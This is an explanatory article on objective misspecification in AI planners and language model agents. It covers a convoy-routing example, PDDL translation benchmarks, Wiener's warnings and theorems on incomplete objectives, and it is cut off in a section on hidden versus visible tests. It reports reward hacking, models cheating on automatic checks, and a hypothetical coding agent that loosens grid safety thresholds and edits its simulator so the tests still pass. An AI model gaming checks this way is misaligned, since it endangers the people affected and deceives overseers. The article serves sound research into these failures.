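# Objective misspecification when AI planners are given high-level instructions

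## What is objective misspecification in planning?

Objective misspecification is a fault in how a person gives a task to a planner, a system that chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal. The planner works towards an objective, which may be a goal, a score or a particular reading of an instruction. The person's purpose is what they want to bring about, including whatever they left unsaid. When the objective and the purpose differ, a plan can do well on the objective and badly on the purpose. This can happen even with an accurate map, a correct search and working vehicles.

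Objective misspecification can appear in a formal search program, a learned policy (a trained rule that maps situations to actions) or a language model agent (a large language model that plans and acts through software tools or a robot). High-level instructions, which name a result and leave the steps to the planner, create the most opportunities for it. For *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026), people watched a task and wrote down the instruction they would give another person. The resulting taxonomy distinguishes instructions that name an action, a resulting physical state or a higher-level intent. For example, "drive up the valley road" names an action, "supplies at the hospital" a state, and "keep the hospital running" an intent. The planner must infer the most when it receives only the intent.

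### The parts of a planner

A planner needs a description of the world before it can search. *Discrete Planning*, a chapter of Steven LaValle's textbook on planning algorithms, sets out the standard one. A state x describes the world at one moment, and the set U(x) holds the actions available in that state. A transition function f gives the state that follows when the planner applies action u:

x′ = f(x, u)

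A planner is given a set of goal states, and a plan is a finite sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one of them. The survey *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025) uses the example of a delivery truck. Each state is a possible arrangement of packages (in the warehouse, on the truck, delivered). In the initial state the packages are in warehouses, and the goal specifies their destinations.

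A goal set specifies which states count as finished, but it doesn't rank the plans that reach them. To rank plans, a planner needs a cost. *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* (2026) gives every action a cost and defines a plan as optimal if the total cost of its actions is as low as possible. According to *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025), optimal planners are less common than satisficing planners, which guarantee only that they reach the goal.

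When actions have uncertain results, researchers usually replace the cost with a reward to maximise and the plan with a policy, but the structure stays the same. A side effect is a change that a plan makes to the world but that appears in neither the goal nor the cost. The objective therefore ranks two plans equally if they differ only in their side effects.

### The supply convoy

A commander instructs a planner to "get the supplies to the field hospital as fast as possible". Three routes lead there, and a military staff would call each one a course of action, meaning a candidate plan for the commander to consider. The planner's objective is to minimize minutes to arrival. The commander would also count a blocked evacuation road as 200 extra minutes and the loss of fuel reserved for ambulances as 100, but the instruction mentions neither.

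| Route | Minutes (the objective) | Side effect | Commander's true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | none | 60 |
| B | 45 | blocks the evacuation road | 245 |
| C | 50 | burns fuel reserved for ambulances | 150 |

The planner picks Route B, which is 15 minutes faster than Route A but 185 worse by the commander's own measure. The objective ranks the routes in the reverse of the correct order, so if a rockfall blocked Route B, the planner would send the convoy down Route C rather than Route A, at a true cost of 150. A satisficing planner told only to deliver the supplies might have returned Route A, but only by luck.

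The figures 200 and 100 are invented, but the result barely depends on them. Route B is 15 minutes faster than Route A, so it is the wrong choice if keeping the evacuation road open is worth more than 15 minutes. For the ambulance fuel, the threshold is 10 minutes. The commander could be sure that the planner chose badly without being able to put a number on either. Whether an objective fits depends on the purpose behind it on the day. If patients at the field hospital would die unless blood arrived within 45 minutes, Route B might be right, and "minutes to arrival" would be a good objective.

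The instruction is also underspecified, which is different from being misspecified. An underspecified instruction leaves open the action, the target or the permitted scope. This one names its target, the field hospital, but leaves the scope open, without specifying which roads the convoy may obstruct or whose fuel it may burn. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a test of language model agents on software operations, also treats a vague target separately from vague wording of the intent. Vagueness does no harm if the planner fills the gap as the commander would have, but it leads to misspecification if the planner fills the gap differently.

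### When does a gap count?

Some gap between objective and purpose is nearly always present, and most gaps are harmless. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that two scores can differ on every plan and still pick the same winner. If the planner counted seconds, or added ten minutes of unloading time to every route, the numbers would change and the ranking would not. Their test looks at which plans come out on top:

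argmax G_S(π) ⊄ Π_H, with π ranging over Π

Here Π is the set of feasible plans, G_S is the score under the stated objective, and Π_H is the set of plans that meet the human requirements. The objective has a defect if at least one top-scoring plan is outside Π_H. In the convoy example, Π contains all three routes, route B alone scores highest, and Π_H contains only route A.

A defect that the test finds in the objective may not lead to an accident, because something else may stop the plan. For example, a constraint layer, which is a component separate from the planner, may reject or alter plans that break stated rules. The system may also require human confirmation, meaning that a person must approve the plan before anyone carries it out.

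Sienicki and Sienicki also prove that if the two scores never differ by more than ε on any feasible plan, the plan that the objective selects falls short of the best one by at most 2ε. For the convoy, the scores differ by 0 on Route A, 100 on Route C and 200 on Route B, so ε is 200 and the bound is 400. The actual loss is 185. An engineer who had checked the objective only on Route A would have measured no error.

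Ordinary engineering checks can also miss the defect. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a document on AI safety research priorities, distinguishes verification, which is checking whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which is checking whether the specification meets the needs of users or society. The convoy planner passes verification because 45 minutes is the minimum, and only validation would reveal the problem with the evacuation road.

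*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) drops the assumption, made so far, that the commander has a true cost and knows what each route does. It starts from a person's expectations about which states the system should reach or avoid. The person picks a reward function that would satisfy those expectations in the world as they understand it. The reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal in the system's model of the task breaks at least one expectation. This explains how a sensible commander can give a bad objective. If the commander believes that every road to the hospital avoids the evacuation traffic, "as fast as possible" is the right objective for the terrain as they picture it, but the fastest real route may run through that traffic.

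Mechergui and Sreedharan give an example with two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor who confuses the switches will write a reward that sends the system to the unsafe state, and any reward that leads to the safe state will look wrong to them. So a search for the "true" reward can fail even with a cooperative person and a capable system. The confusion doesn't change the person's underlying expectation, such as ending up safe or keeping the evacuation road open, and this is what Mechergui and Sreedharan try to recover. In *Goal Alignment* (2023), they had already criticized most research for blaming the awkwardness of reward functions and overlooking the mismatch between what people expect of a system and what it does.

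### Failures with other causes

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) notes that a system with a well-specified objective can still cause harm, so a blocked evacuation road does not prove that the objective was at fault. Four other causes of harm are easy to confuse with misspecification.

A *factual error* is a mistake about the world. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line by overloading it, because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Unlike a misspecified objective, a factual error can be fixed by giving the planner the correct information. If the grid agent's objective is sound, it will change its plan once it has the maintenance record. The convoy planner, however, still picks Route B after being told that it blocks the evacuation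 road, because its objective doesn't take the road into account.

*Poor execution* means that the system fails to carry out a task whose goal is sound. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.

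A *goal wrongly learned in training* is harder to distinguish from misspecification. In training, the same agent shared its world with an expert partner that visited the spheres in the correct order, and it learned to follow. When the researchers swapped in a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, skilfully avoiding obstacles and collecting negative reward throughout. The reward was correct the whole time, though from outside the behaviour looks just like misspecification, since a capable system is pursuing something nobody wanted. The fault arose in training, where following the partner earned the same score as visiting the spheres in order, so rewriting the reward would not have addressed it. In another of the researchers' simulated worlds, longer training episodes with more varied situations fixed a similar fault without any change to the reward.

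With a *deliberately harmful order*, the objective matches the user's purpose, but the purpose is bad. Shah, Irpan and colleagues give the example of a hacker who gets an AI system's help in attacking critical infrastructure. A planner that served its user's purpose more faithfully would make this case worse.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues say that their risk areas overlap, as the convoy example shows. They call a harm a mistake if the system did not know its actions would cause it, and misalignment if the system knowingly caused it against the developer's intent. If the planner's states include a variable for the evacuation road but the cost ignores it, the harm looks like misalignment on their very broad notion of knowing. If the variable is removed, the same trucks on the same road look like a mistake, although the commander's problem is identical. It is therefore safer to check the objective,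 the map, the training and the execution before attributing an observed failure to any of them, as Sienicki and Sienicki also urge. Reward hacking, in which a system raises its score in ways its designers never meant to reward, falls under misspecification.

### Wiener's war-game machine

The idea predates most planning software. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in *Science* on 6 May 1960, adapting a lecture he had given in Chicago the previous December. He argued against the belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. His evidence was a checkers program that adjusted the weights in its evaluation of moves by comparing games won with games lost. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer.

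Wiener then applied this to nuclear war, where he thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day help decide when to use the weapons. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, and the weapons would have changed by then anyway. It would have to learn from war games, as officers do, and those need rules for deciding who wins. If those rules (the objective) differ from what the country actually wants (the purpose), Wiener wrote, the machine may well find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifices everything else, including national survival. This was a conditional argument about a machine that did not exist. The checkers program supported only half of it, by showing that a learning machine can outplay its maker.

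Wiener also worried that a badly instructed machine could act too fast for the usual remedy, switching it off, to work. He argued that human control depends on feedback, because a person has to see what is happening and understand it before acting. He compared the problem to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may work but send back no sense of the body's position, so the patient cannot stand. Similarly, an operator with a working off switch but no timely information cannot control the machine. Learning makes this worse, because the operator no longer follows the steps by which the machine reaches its decisions and may understand them only long after it has finished.

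A machine's speed matters only relative to how quickly the people in charge can learn of a problem and act. In Wiener's most ordinary example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Six months is a long time for a machine, but the owner still found out too late. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with the convoy, where 45 minutes is plenty of time to turn the trucks round if somebody tells the commander about the evacuation road before the first ambulance meets them on it.

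If a machine is slow and its actions are reversible, a person can start with a poor objective and correct it along the way. Wiener concluded that a machine whose actions are fast and irrevocable removes that chance, so the purpose put into it at the start must be the real one and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". Planning researchers began writing rules against harm into planners only in the 1990s. Wiener thought the problem arises before planning begins, in the communication between person and machine. When the two work together and the machine has received an incomplete account of the purpose, he expected a bad result.

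## How does an instruction lose meaning on its way to the planner?

A search program can't act on an order like "Get the supplies to the field hospital as fast as possible" until it is turned into a goal set and a cost. Commonly, an engineer or a language model translates the order into a formal goal, and a conventional planner searches for a way to reach it. It is also common for a language model agent to read the order and start acting on it without a formal goal. Translation leaves a text that a person can inspect before any supplies move, but an agent may never write down how it interpreted the order.

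### Translation into PDDL

Most work on translation uses the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL task has two files, a domain file and a problem file. The domain file lists the available actions, what each one requires and what it changes. The problem file lists the objects involved, the facts that are true at the start, and the goal. Suppose the commander words the order more carefully this time: "Deliver the supplies to the field hospital and leave the evacuation road clear."

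| | Goal | Cheapest plan that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | `(:goal (and (at supplies hospital) (clear evac-road)))` | Load the supplies, drive them to the hospital, unload |
| Valid but wrong | `(:goal (and (at truck1 hospital) (clear evac-road)))` | Drive an empty truck to the hospital |

The keyword `:goal` introduces what must be true when the plan ends, and `and` requires every condition inside its brackets. The predicate `at` relates a thing to a place, and the predicate `clear` describes a property of a road. The other names are objects from the problem file. The faulty goal has `truck1` where the correct one has `supplies`. If the supplies are still in the depot, the planner sends the truck off empty, because loading them would add an action to the plan. It then reports success without an error message.

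Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, define the set of goal states as

S_g = {s ∈ S | g ⊆ s}

Here S is the set of possible states, each state s is the set of facts true in it, and g is the set of facts listed in the goal. A plan meets the goal if it ends in any state that contains the goal facts, whatever its side effects. Because the definition applies only to the last state, a column of trucks could block the evacuation road for half an hour and still satisfy `(clear evac-road)` by moving off at the end. The goal therefore expresses "leave the road clear" rather than "keep the road clear". Extended versions of PDDL can set conditions on the whole plan, but the translator has to identify that the order needs one.

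### Direct reading by an agent

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the second route. A checkout keeps timing out, so the user tells a coding agent to add a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, with only the response lost. An agent that builds the module as requested will charge those customers twice.

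Liu and colleagues distinguish the requirements the user stated, those the agent inferred, and those the task actually imposes. The inferred requirements serve as the agent's objective. If the agent relies only on the instruction, its objective is no better than the user's partial understanding of the problem. In this case, the user did not know that double charging was a risk, so they could not have mentioned it.

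### Freestone's case against ordinary language

Jamie Freestone argues in *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army, that instructions lose meaning because of natural language itself. Drawing on biology, Freestone treats all communication as an attempt to control a receiver's behaviour without force. Human language evolved among people whose interests partly conflicted and who used it more for gossip and persuasion than for orders. Freestone argues that this made it ambiguous and heavily dependent on shared context. In a programming language, by contrast, each symbol has one meaning and the programmer must spell out everything the machine needs.

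An instruction can be ambiguous. If a user asks an agent to book a flight for "next Wednesday, some time around 7", the phrase could mean either of two Wednesdays. Even when the words are clear, the receiver may need context to understand the instruction. Soldiers know without being told that they should avoid casualties on a mission, but no receiver could infer that from the order alone. Similarly, "as fast as possible" in the convoy order is clear, but a driver from the unit would also know about the evacuation road, which the order doesn't mention.

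Armies have long tried to make up for the weaknesses of natural language with standard order formats, brevity codes and readback, in which the receiver repeats the message. Freestone notes that vague orders still led to disaster in the charge of the Light Brigade and at Gettysburg. Agents add another step, because they must turn loose language into something exact: program code, a structured request to other software, clicks on a user's computer, or a message to another person. The commander's intent can get lost in any of these conversions. Freestone expects models to improve but doesn't expect natural language to, and recommends that the army confine agents to low-stakes work.

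The argument combines linguistics, evolutionary theory and military history, but includes no experiment. Its weakest step is assuming that an ambiguous sentence is also ambiguous to its receiver. Most human orders are ambiguous on paper but clear to someone who knows the situation. Whether people can command an agent in English therefore depends partly on how much it can find out about the situation.

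Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks with five true requirements each. The opening instruction covered at most two of the five, but an agent could discover all of them from the project's code, records and behaviour. Each model received the same instruction under two system prompts. One told it to treat the instruction as the complete specification, and the other told it to treat the instruction as evidence and investigate. For the eight strongest models, the second prompt raised the share of requirements met at the first submission by 16 to 34 percentage points. Since the instruction was the same under both prompts, a good part of the loss of meaning came from how the models read it.

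A formal language also solves less of the problem than Freestone suggests. "Minimise minutes to arrival" has only one meaning, but a planner given that objective still sends the convoy down Route B. Programming languages remove ambiguity by requiring the writer to specify everything, and a writer who forgets the evacuation road in English will also forget it in PDDL.

Freestone's claim about context has better support. Even with the prompt to investigate, the same eight models' completion rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower than when the instruction listed every requirement. GPT-5.6-Sol's rate fell from 64% to 11%. Liu and colleagues audited 100 failed attempts, some by much weaker models, and found that 72 came from mishandling available evidence. In some of these, the agent ran a test that printed the violation but never fixed it. Similarly, *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh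 and Wetter, 2026) found that the best of 16 models passed only 48.3% of 205 scenarios built around unstated constraints, and *AM-Bench* (2026) reports that agents seldom ask about unclear constraints.

Freestone also points out that giving agents more context means giving them access to more data, some of it sensitive. The measured failure rates make it reasonable to keep agents away from high-stakes orders for now, but those rates can change, unlike the evolutionary history of language. Freestone's warning that attackers can hide commands in text an agent reads does not depend on the failure rates or on that history.

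### How accurate is translation?

Published accuracy figures for translation into PDDL range from 18% to 97%. The lower ones come mostly from Planetarium, Zuo and colleagues' benchmark of 145,918 pairs of English descriptions and PDDL problems in three simple worlds: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms, and painting floor tiles. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) later tested newer models on 60 Planetarium problems. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) used its own set of 90 goals, mainly for testing video games.

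| Test | What the model had to write | Model | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | whole problem file | GPT-4o | 24.8% |
| Zuo and colleagues | whole problem file | Gemma 2 27B, trained on the benchmark's examples | 34.2% |
| Rosa and colleagues | whole problem file | GPT-4.1-mini | 18% |
| Rosa and colleagues | whole problem file | GPT-5.5 | 93% |
| Rosa and colleagues | whole problem file | Claude Opus 4.7 | 97% |
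| Balyo and colleagues | goal only, or a refusal | six models from 2025 | 92–96% |

Of the problem files GPT-4o wrote for the Planetarium benchmark, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right task. A planner can check whether a goal is reachable, but not whether it is what the user wanted. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) points out that a model can weaken the goal or drop a constraint and still produce a solvable problem.

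Zuo and colleagues wrote an equivalence test to find which translations were correct. It turns each problem file into a graph, with one node for every object and every fact. It then adds any unstated facts that must be true when the goal is met, and looks for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the generated graph identical to the reference. If the instruction is to build a tower of three blocks, any choice of blocks passes.

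The test covers the whole problem file, so a translation with a perfect goal still fails if one starting fact is wrong. Many failures also had little to do with misinterpreting the instruction. Models repeatedly added object types, a PDDL feature that the blocks and balls worlds do not use, apparently because published versions of those worlds often include them. Accuracy rose sharply when Zuo and colleagues ignored this error. The 24.8% therefore understates how often GPT-4o interpreted the instruction correctly.

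The largest difference is between generations of models. Rosa and colleagues used the same equivalence test without giving the models worked examples, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 100% after up to two rounds of automatic feedback and repair. Sixty problems is a small sample, and the benchmark has been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen parts of it in training. Even so, the older scores no longer describe what leading models can do. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites the range from 24.8% to 34.2% as evidence that specification is the bottleneck in making agents safe. Both ends of the range come from models released in 2024, and the survey gives seven of its nine main claims the lowest certainty rating.

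The high scores also have limits. Rosa and colleagues say that most of their descriptions are already close to the structure of the PDDL they should produce. Balyo and colleagues collected goals from employees of their company, more than half of them written by people who had never used PDDL. Some of these goals are closer to real orders ("Restore the player's health to maximum"), but others read like PDDL in prose, giving a numbered kerb for every car. Balyo and colleagues also refined their prompt over several rounds and supplied the domain file and the list of objects.

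Instructions about speed cause particular trouble. In PDDL, "as fast as possible" belongs in a separate metric clause, which specifies what to minimise. When Rosa and colleagues moved to problems with durations and quantities, all of which had such a clause, at least 93% of the final files from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 passed every automatic check, including a review by a language model. Yet only 7% and 25% respectively matched the reference file. The comparison fails some harmless variants, so some of the other files may have been correct. But typical faults included missing or incorrect metric clauses, which change the objective. Balyo and colleagues asked only for the goal clause, yet counted "Collect 40000 resources as fast as possible" as translatable. A goal clause can specify the 40,000 resources, but not that they should be collected as fast as possible.

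All of these tests also assume a correct domain file, which is harder to write. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TEXT2WORLD*, had models write the domain from a description. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, had F1 scores below 60% for both the actions' preconditions and their effects. F1 penalises both missing and superfluous items, and most errors were omissions. If the convoy's domain file doesn't include the fact that trucks on Route B block the evacuation road, `(clear evac-road)` stays true in the planner's model while ambulances queue behind the trucks.

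### Goals substituted for wishes that PDDL cannot express

Half of the 90 goals that Balyo and colleagues used had no correct translation into PDDL. Some needed facts that the domain did not record, such as which weapon killed an opponent. Others compared two courses of events or were deliberately vague ("build an army of 5 tanks"). The correct answer was that the goal could not be expressed. When a model wrote a PDDL goal anyway, the researchers counted it as a false positive.

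Each of the six models produced two to four false positives on the 45 inexpressible goals, a rate of 4% to 9%. False positives were the most common kind of error, with 18 in total, compared with nine false negatives, in which a model rejected a goal it could have translated.

A false positive is a small, countable case of objective misspecification. The user gives a goal that the formal language can't express, and the model substitutes a similar one that the language can express. For example, one of the inexpressible goals is "harvest 10000 resources within 20 minutes of gameplay". The closest available PDDL would be `(<= 10000 (resources p1))`, which requires player 1 to hold at least 10,000 resources but omits the deadline. A planner would solve this without raising an error, and a user who saw only the finished plan would have no sign that the deadline was missing.

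The rate probably understates the problem in ordinary use. Balyo and colleagues explicitly invited models to decline and gave examples in the prompt of why a goal might be inexpressible. They added the examples because an earlier version had produced many more false positives. They also did not check whether a model that declined gave the right reason.

Models also write goals that involve physical objects missing from the scene. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models household tasks and a list of the objects in the scene, and had them write goals in another formal language. In one condition, the scene contained nothing the task needed, so the correct output was no goal. Of the objects Llama 3.3 70B named in its goals, 37.6% did not exist in the scene, compared with 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

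Invented objects are fairly easy to catch, because a program can compare the goal with the list of objects in the home. Substituted objects are harder to catch. When told to turn on a washing machine in a home without one, some models wrote a goal of turning on the shower instead. The shower was on the list, so the goal passed the check. Those models are now old, but a newer model can make the same substitution if it treats every instruction as something it must translate into a goal.

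### Wishes that the speaker never stated

Even a perfect translator works only from what the person said. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a person who asks a bank's chatbot to pay their rent, expecting it to schedule the payment for the end of the month on a credit card. "Rent paid" is an accurate translation of the request, but the chatbot pays at once from the current account, which empties the account and triggers overdraft fees.

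Sikes and Sreedharan define the fault formally, adapting earlier work by Mechergui and Sreedharan. Let G_H be the goal as the person stated it and G* the full set of things they want. Let T(π, I, D) be the state that results from carrying out plan π from the starting state I under the domain D. The stated goal is misaligned if there is a plan π for which

T(π, I, D) ⊇ G_H, but T(π, I, D) ⊉ G*

For the original convoy order, G_H contains only "supplies at the hospital", while G* also contains "evacuation road clear" and "ambulance fuel untouched". Routes B and C both satisfy G_H but not G*, so the stated goal is misaligned.

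Sikes and Sreedharan also measured how well models recover goals missing from an instruction. They took standard planning problems, deleted some of the goals at random, and asked models to list all of the person's goals. The models also received the plan that the person expected the system to follow. Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest model, gave a complete and exact list for 12% to 52% of the problems, depending on the domain. In the block-stacking problems, a quarter of its answers included goals that the person did not have. Larger models might do better, and real unstated goals are often easier to guess than randomly deleted ones because almost everyone shares some of them, such as avoiding an overdraft.

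Some requirements, however, cannot be inferred from the information a model has. Liu and colleagues examined 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project, and the other 48% had to come from the user. The need to keep the convoy off the evacuation road could be of either kind. If the road appears on the planner's map with its purpose marked, a capable agent may work out that the convoy should avoid it. If the commander decided this morning to evacuate patients along an ordinary farm road and has told nobody, that requirement will be missing from any translation of the order.

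## Why can a stronger planner do more harm with the same objective?

When an objective leaves out the evacuation road, the damage depends on how many plans the planner can find. Suppose three planners have the same objective, minutes to arrival, and differ only in how far they search.

| Routes found | Route chosen | Minutes (the objective) | Commander's true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 60 | 60 |
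| A and C | C | 50 | 150 |
| A, B and C | B | 45 | 245 |

Finding more routes can never make the best score worse, so the minutes fall at each step. An engineer who tracked only the minutes would see steady improvement, even though the true cost quadruples over the same steps.

More search doesn't always do harm, because it finds good plans as well as bad ones. The outcome depends on whether the plans that score best are also the damaging ones. If the ambulances had fuel to spare that day, Route C would do no harm, and the middle planner would beat the weakest one by 10 minutes.

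According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people or machines make it their target. Researchers distinguish the stated objective, called a proxy, from the true reward or utility, which measures what people actually want. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high proxy score goes together with real quality early in training. Reward hacking begins when further optimisation raises the proxy but lowers the true reward.

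### Why optimisation uses up what the objective omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a theorem about when this must happen. In their model, a state of the world s is a list of L attributes, and a person's utility U(s) rises with each of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, expressed as a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. The machine's objective counts only J of the attributes, with J < L. Each attribute i cannot fall below a floor b_i.

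If the machine settles on a final state s*, every omitted attribute in it has reached its floor. To see why, suppose that some omitted attribute k is still above its floor. The machine can lower k by a small amount ε, which frees some of the shared resource, and spend that resource on raising a counted attribute j by δ:

s′ = s* − ε·e_k + δ·e_j

Here e_k and e_j stand for one unit of each attribute. The new state is feasible and scores higher, so s* was not the best state. This argument holds even if the objective doesn't penalize k, as long as k uses something that j could use.

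A floor may be tolerable, so this alone doesn't show that the person ends up worse off. The main theorem shows that the loss can be unlimited if, roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact for every u.) Then, for any level of utility, however low, optimising an incomplete objective eventually lowers the person's utility to that level, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Diminishing returns are a typical reason for the compactness condition to hold. For example, the tenth minute saved is worth less than the first, while each further cut to the ambulances' fuel does more harm.

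Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being equally, but the objective counts only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 2 units each and the other two at 6.8 each, that nothing can go below zero, and that the system shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first. Pursuing the incomplete objective at first raises total utility, from about 17.6 to 20 when all four quantities reach 5. Total utility then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement reach 7.1 each and the other two reach zero. The objective rises throughout, from 4 to 14.1.

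The example also shows how the theorem's assumptions can fail. Utility stops falling at 14.1 because the floors are at zero, so the loss is limited. Similarly, if the worst the convoy can do is block one road for one morning, the theorem's conclusion that utility becomes "arbitrarily low" doesn't apply. The theorem also concerns optimisation carried to its limit, and a planner that stops early may stop while utility is still near its peak.

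Two changes to the set-up remove the guarantee of harm. The first is to have the machine hold every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in a suitably chosen objective is then a gain in utility, but it is hard to hold constant a long list of things that nobody has written down. The second change is to let the person update the objective along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this yields steady improvement if the objective counts the attributes that matter most at the moment, the machine doesn't waste resources, and it changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react. The last condition formalizes Wiener's point about speed. If the machine can waste resources, then in the worst case it gives up a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, and the best response is to switch it off at once.

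### How much would a safe objective have to specify?

A newer theorem asks how much information an objective must contain. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study objectives that score only outcomes and stay fixed after the designer has written them. Their agent knows its environment and optimises perfectly. Let r* be the true reward and r̂ the objective. To keep the agent's expected true reward above a safety threshold V, the objective must satisfy

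I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(V ‖ v)

I(r*; r̂) is the number of bits of information that the objective carries about the true reward. p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. v is close to zero if optimising an arbitrary objective usually ends badly. D is a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities, and it grows as v shrinks. The factor 1/p arises because the agent may be unable to reach any one safe outcome, so the objective has to rank many alternatives correctly.

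Marklund and colleagues conclude that the required information is prohibitive, but this depends heavily on the values chosen for V, v and p. With V = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photo files. Their figure is prohibitive because they suppose that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, which makes v extremely small.

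The theorem also assumes that the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other. Under this assumption, a commander who ruled out blocking the evacuation road would convey nothing about blocking the hospital gate, although any human driver would draw the connection. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by letting the agent generalise perfectly within clusters of similar outcomes, but not between clusters, and argue that the bound can stay just as large. The proof does not establish how far real systems generalise from one forbidden outcome to another, which is an empirical question.

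The paper's example of a catastrophe has the same structure as the convoy example. A coding agent maintains software for an electricity grid, and its objective rewards fewer outages and more passed simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could patch either fault after noticing it, but listing all such faults in advance is difficult. An agent acting at random would be harmless here, because even getting a change to the grid software accepted takes skill.

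Marklund and colleagues also prove that a limited amount of optimisation can help, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Even if the objective can carry only a few bits of information, some combination of objective and degree of restraint does better than acting without information. A designer would still have to find that combination, because the proof only shows that it exists.

### Simulated traffic, epidemics and insulin

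Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the first systematic experiments on this question in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy by trial and error from a reward, in four simulated environments: motorway traffic, the response to COVID-19 in a city modelled on Austin, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty rewards, or proxies, for these environments. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some replaced one consideration with another, and one measured the right thing in too small an area. They then trained policies with neural networks of different sizes, the largest between 100 and 10,000 times the size of the smallest, and compared the proxy reward with the true one.

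For five of the nine faulty rewards, the true reward fell as the networks grew. For four of those five, it fell suddenly at a particular network size, as the policy switched to a different strategy.

In the clearest case, a few automated cars had to merge onto a motorway among human drivers. The goal was a short average commute, but the networks controlling the cars were rewarded for high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the automated cars on the slip road and never merged. This raised the average speed, because the many cars on the motorway could flow freely, but the passengers in the few stopped cars never completed their commutes. A city that had tested only the small networks would have had little warning of this failure.

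The faulty rewards did not look obviously wrong either. In most cases, the proxy correlated strongly and positively with the true reward, yet the true reward still fell. Correlation measures how well the two agree in the situations a policy usually visits, but a stronger policy steers toward other situations.

The result is narrower than the headline figures suggest. Three of the five falls in true reward, and three of the four sudden ones, occurred in the traffic simulator. Whether the other two count as failures depends on the system's intended purpose. In the epidemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their true reward includes the political cost of early restrictions. The larger insulin policy lowered the patient's medical risk but used more insulin,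 which was worse for a patient mainly concerned about the bill. Four faulty rewards did no harm as networks grew, although longer training on one of them, in the Atari game, eventually lowered the true reward. In these experiments, a stronger learner with a misspecified objective therefore risked causing harm but did not always do so.

### Ability and search effort have different effects

Later work confirmed the pattern for language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), whose findings *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises, optimised models against a learned imitation of human judgement. The imitation's score kept rising while true performance peaked and then declined. A second, fixed model stood in for human raters to measure true performance, so the experiment shows the divergence under laboratory conditions. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small language models on problems with an automatic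 check, and the models began cheating at about the point where the true reward levelled off or started to drop.

Pan and colleagues treated a bigger network, longer training and finer control as forms of optimisation power. Researchers working with coding agents have since separated the model's ability from the effort spent searching for a high score, and found that the two have opposite effects.

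Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. Each task came with a written specification and a set of visible tests, which checked features one at a time. A hidden set of tests checked the same features in combination, as the specification required. The gap is the difference between the two pass rates:

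Δ = s_visible − s_hidden

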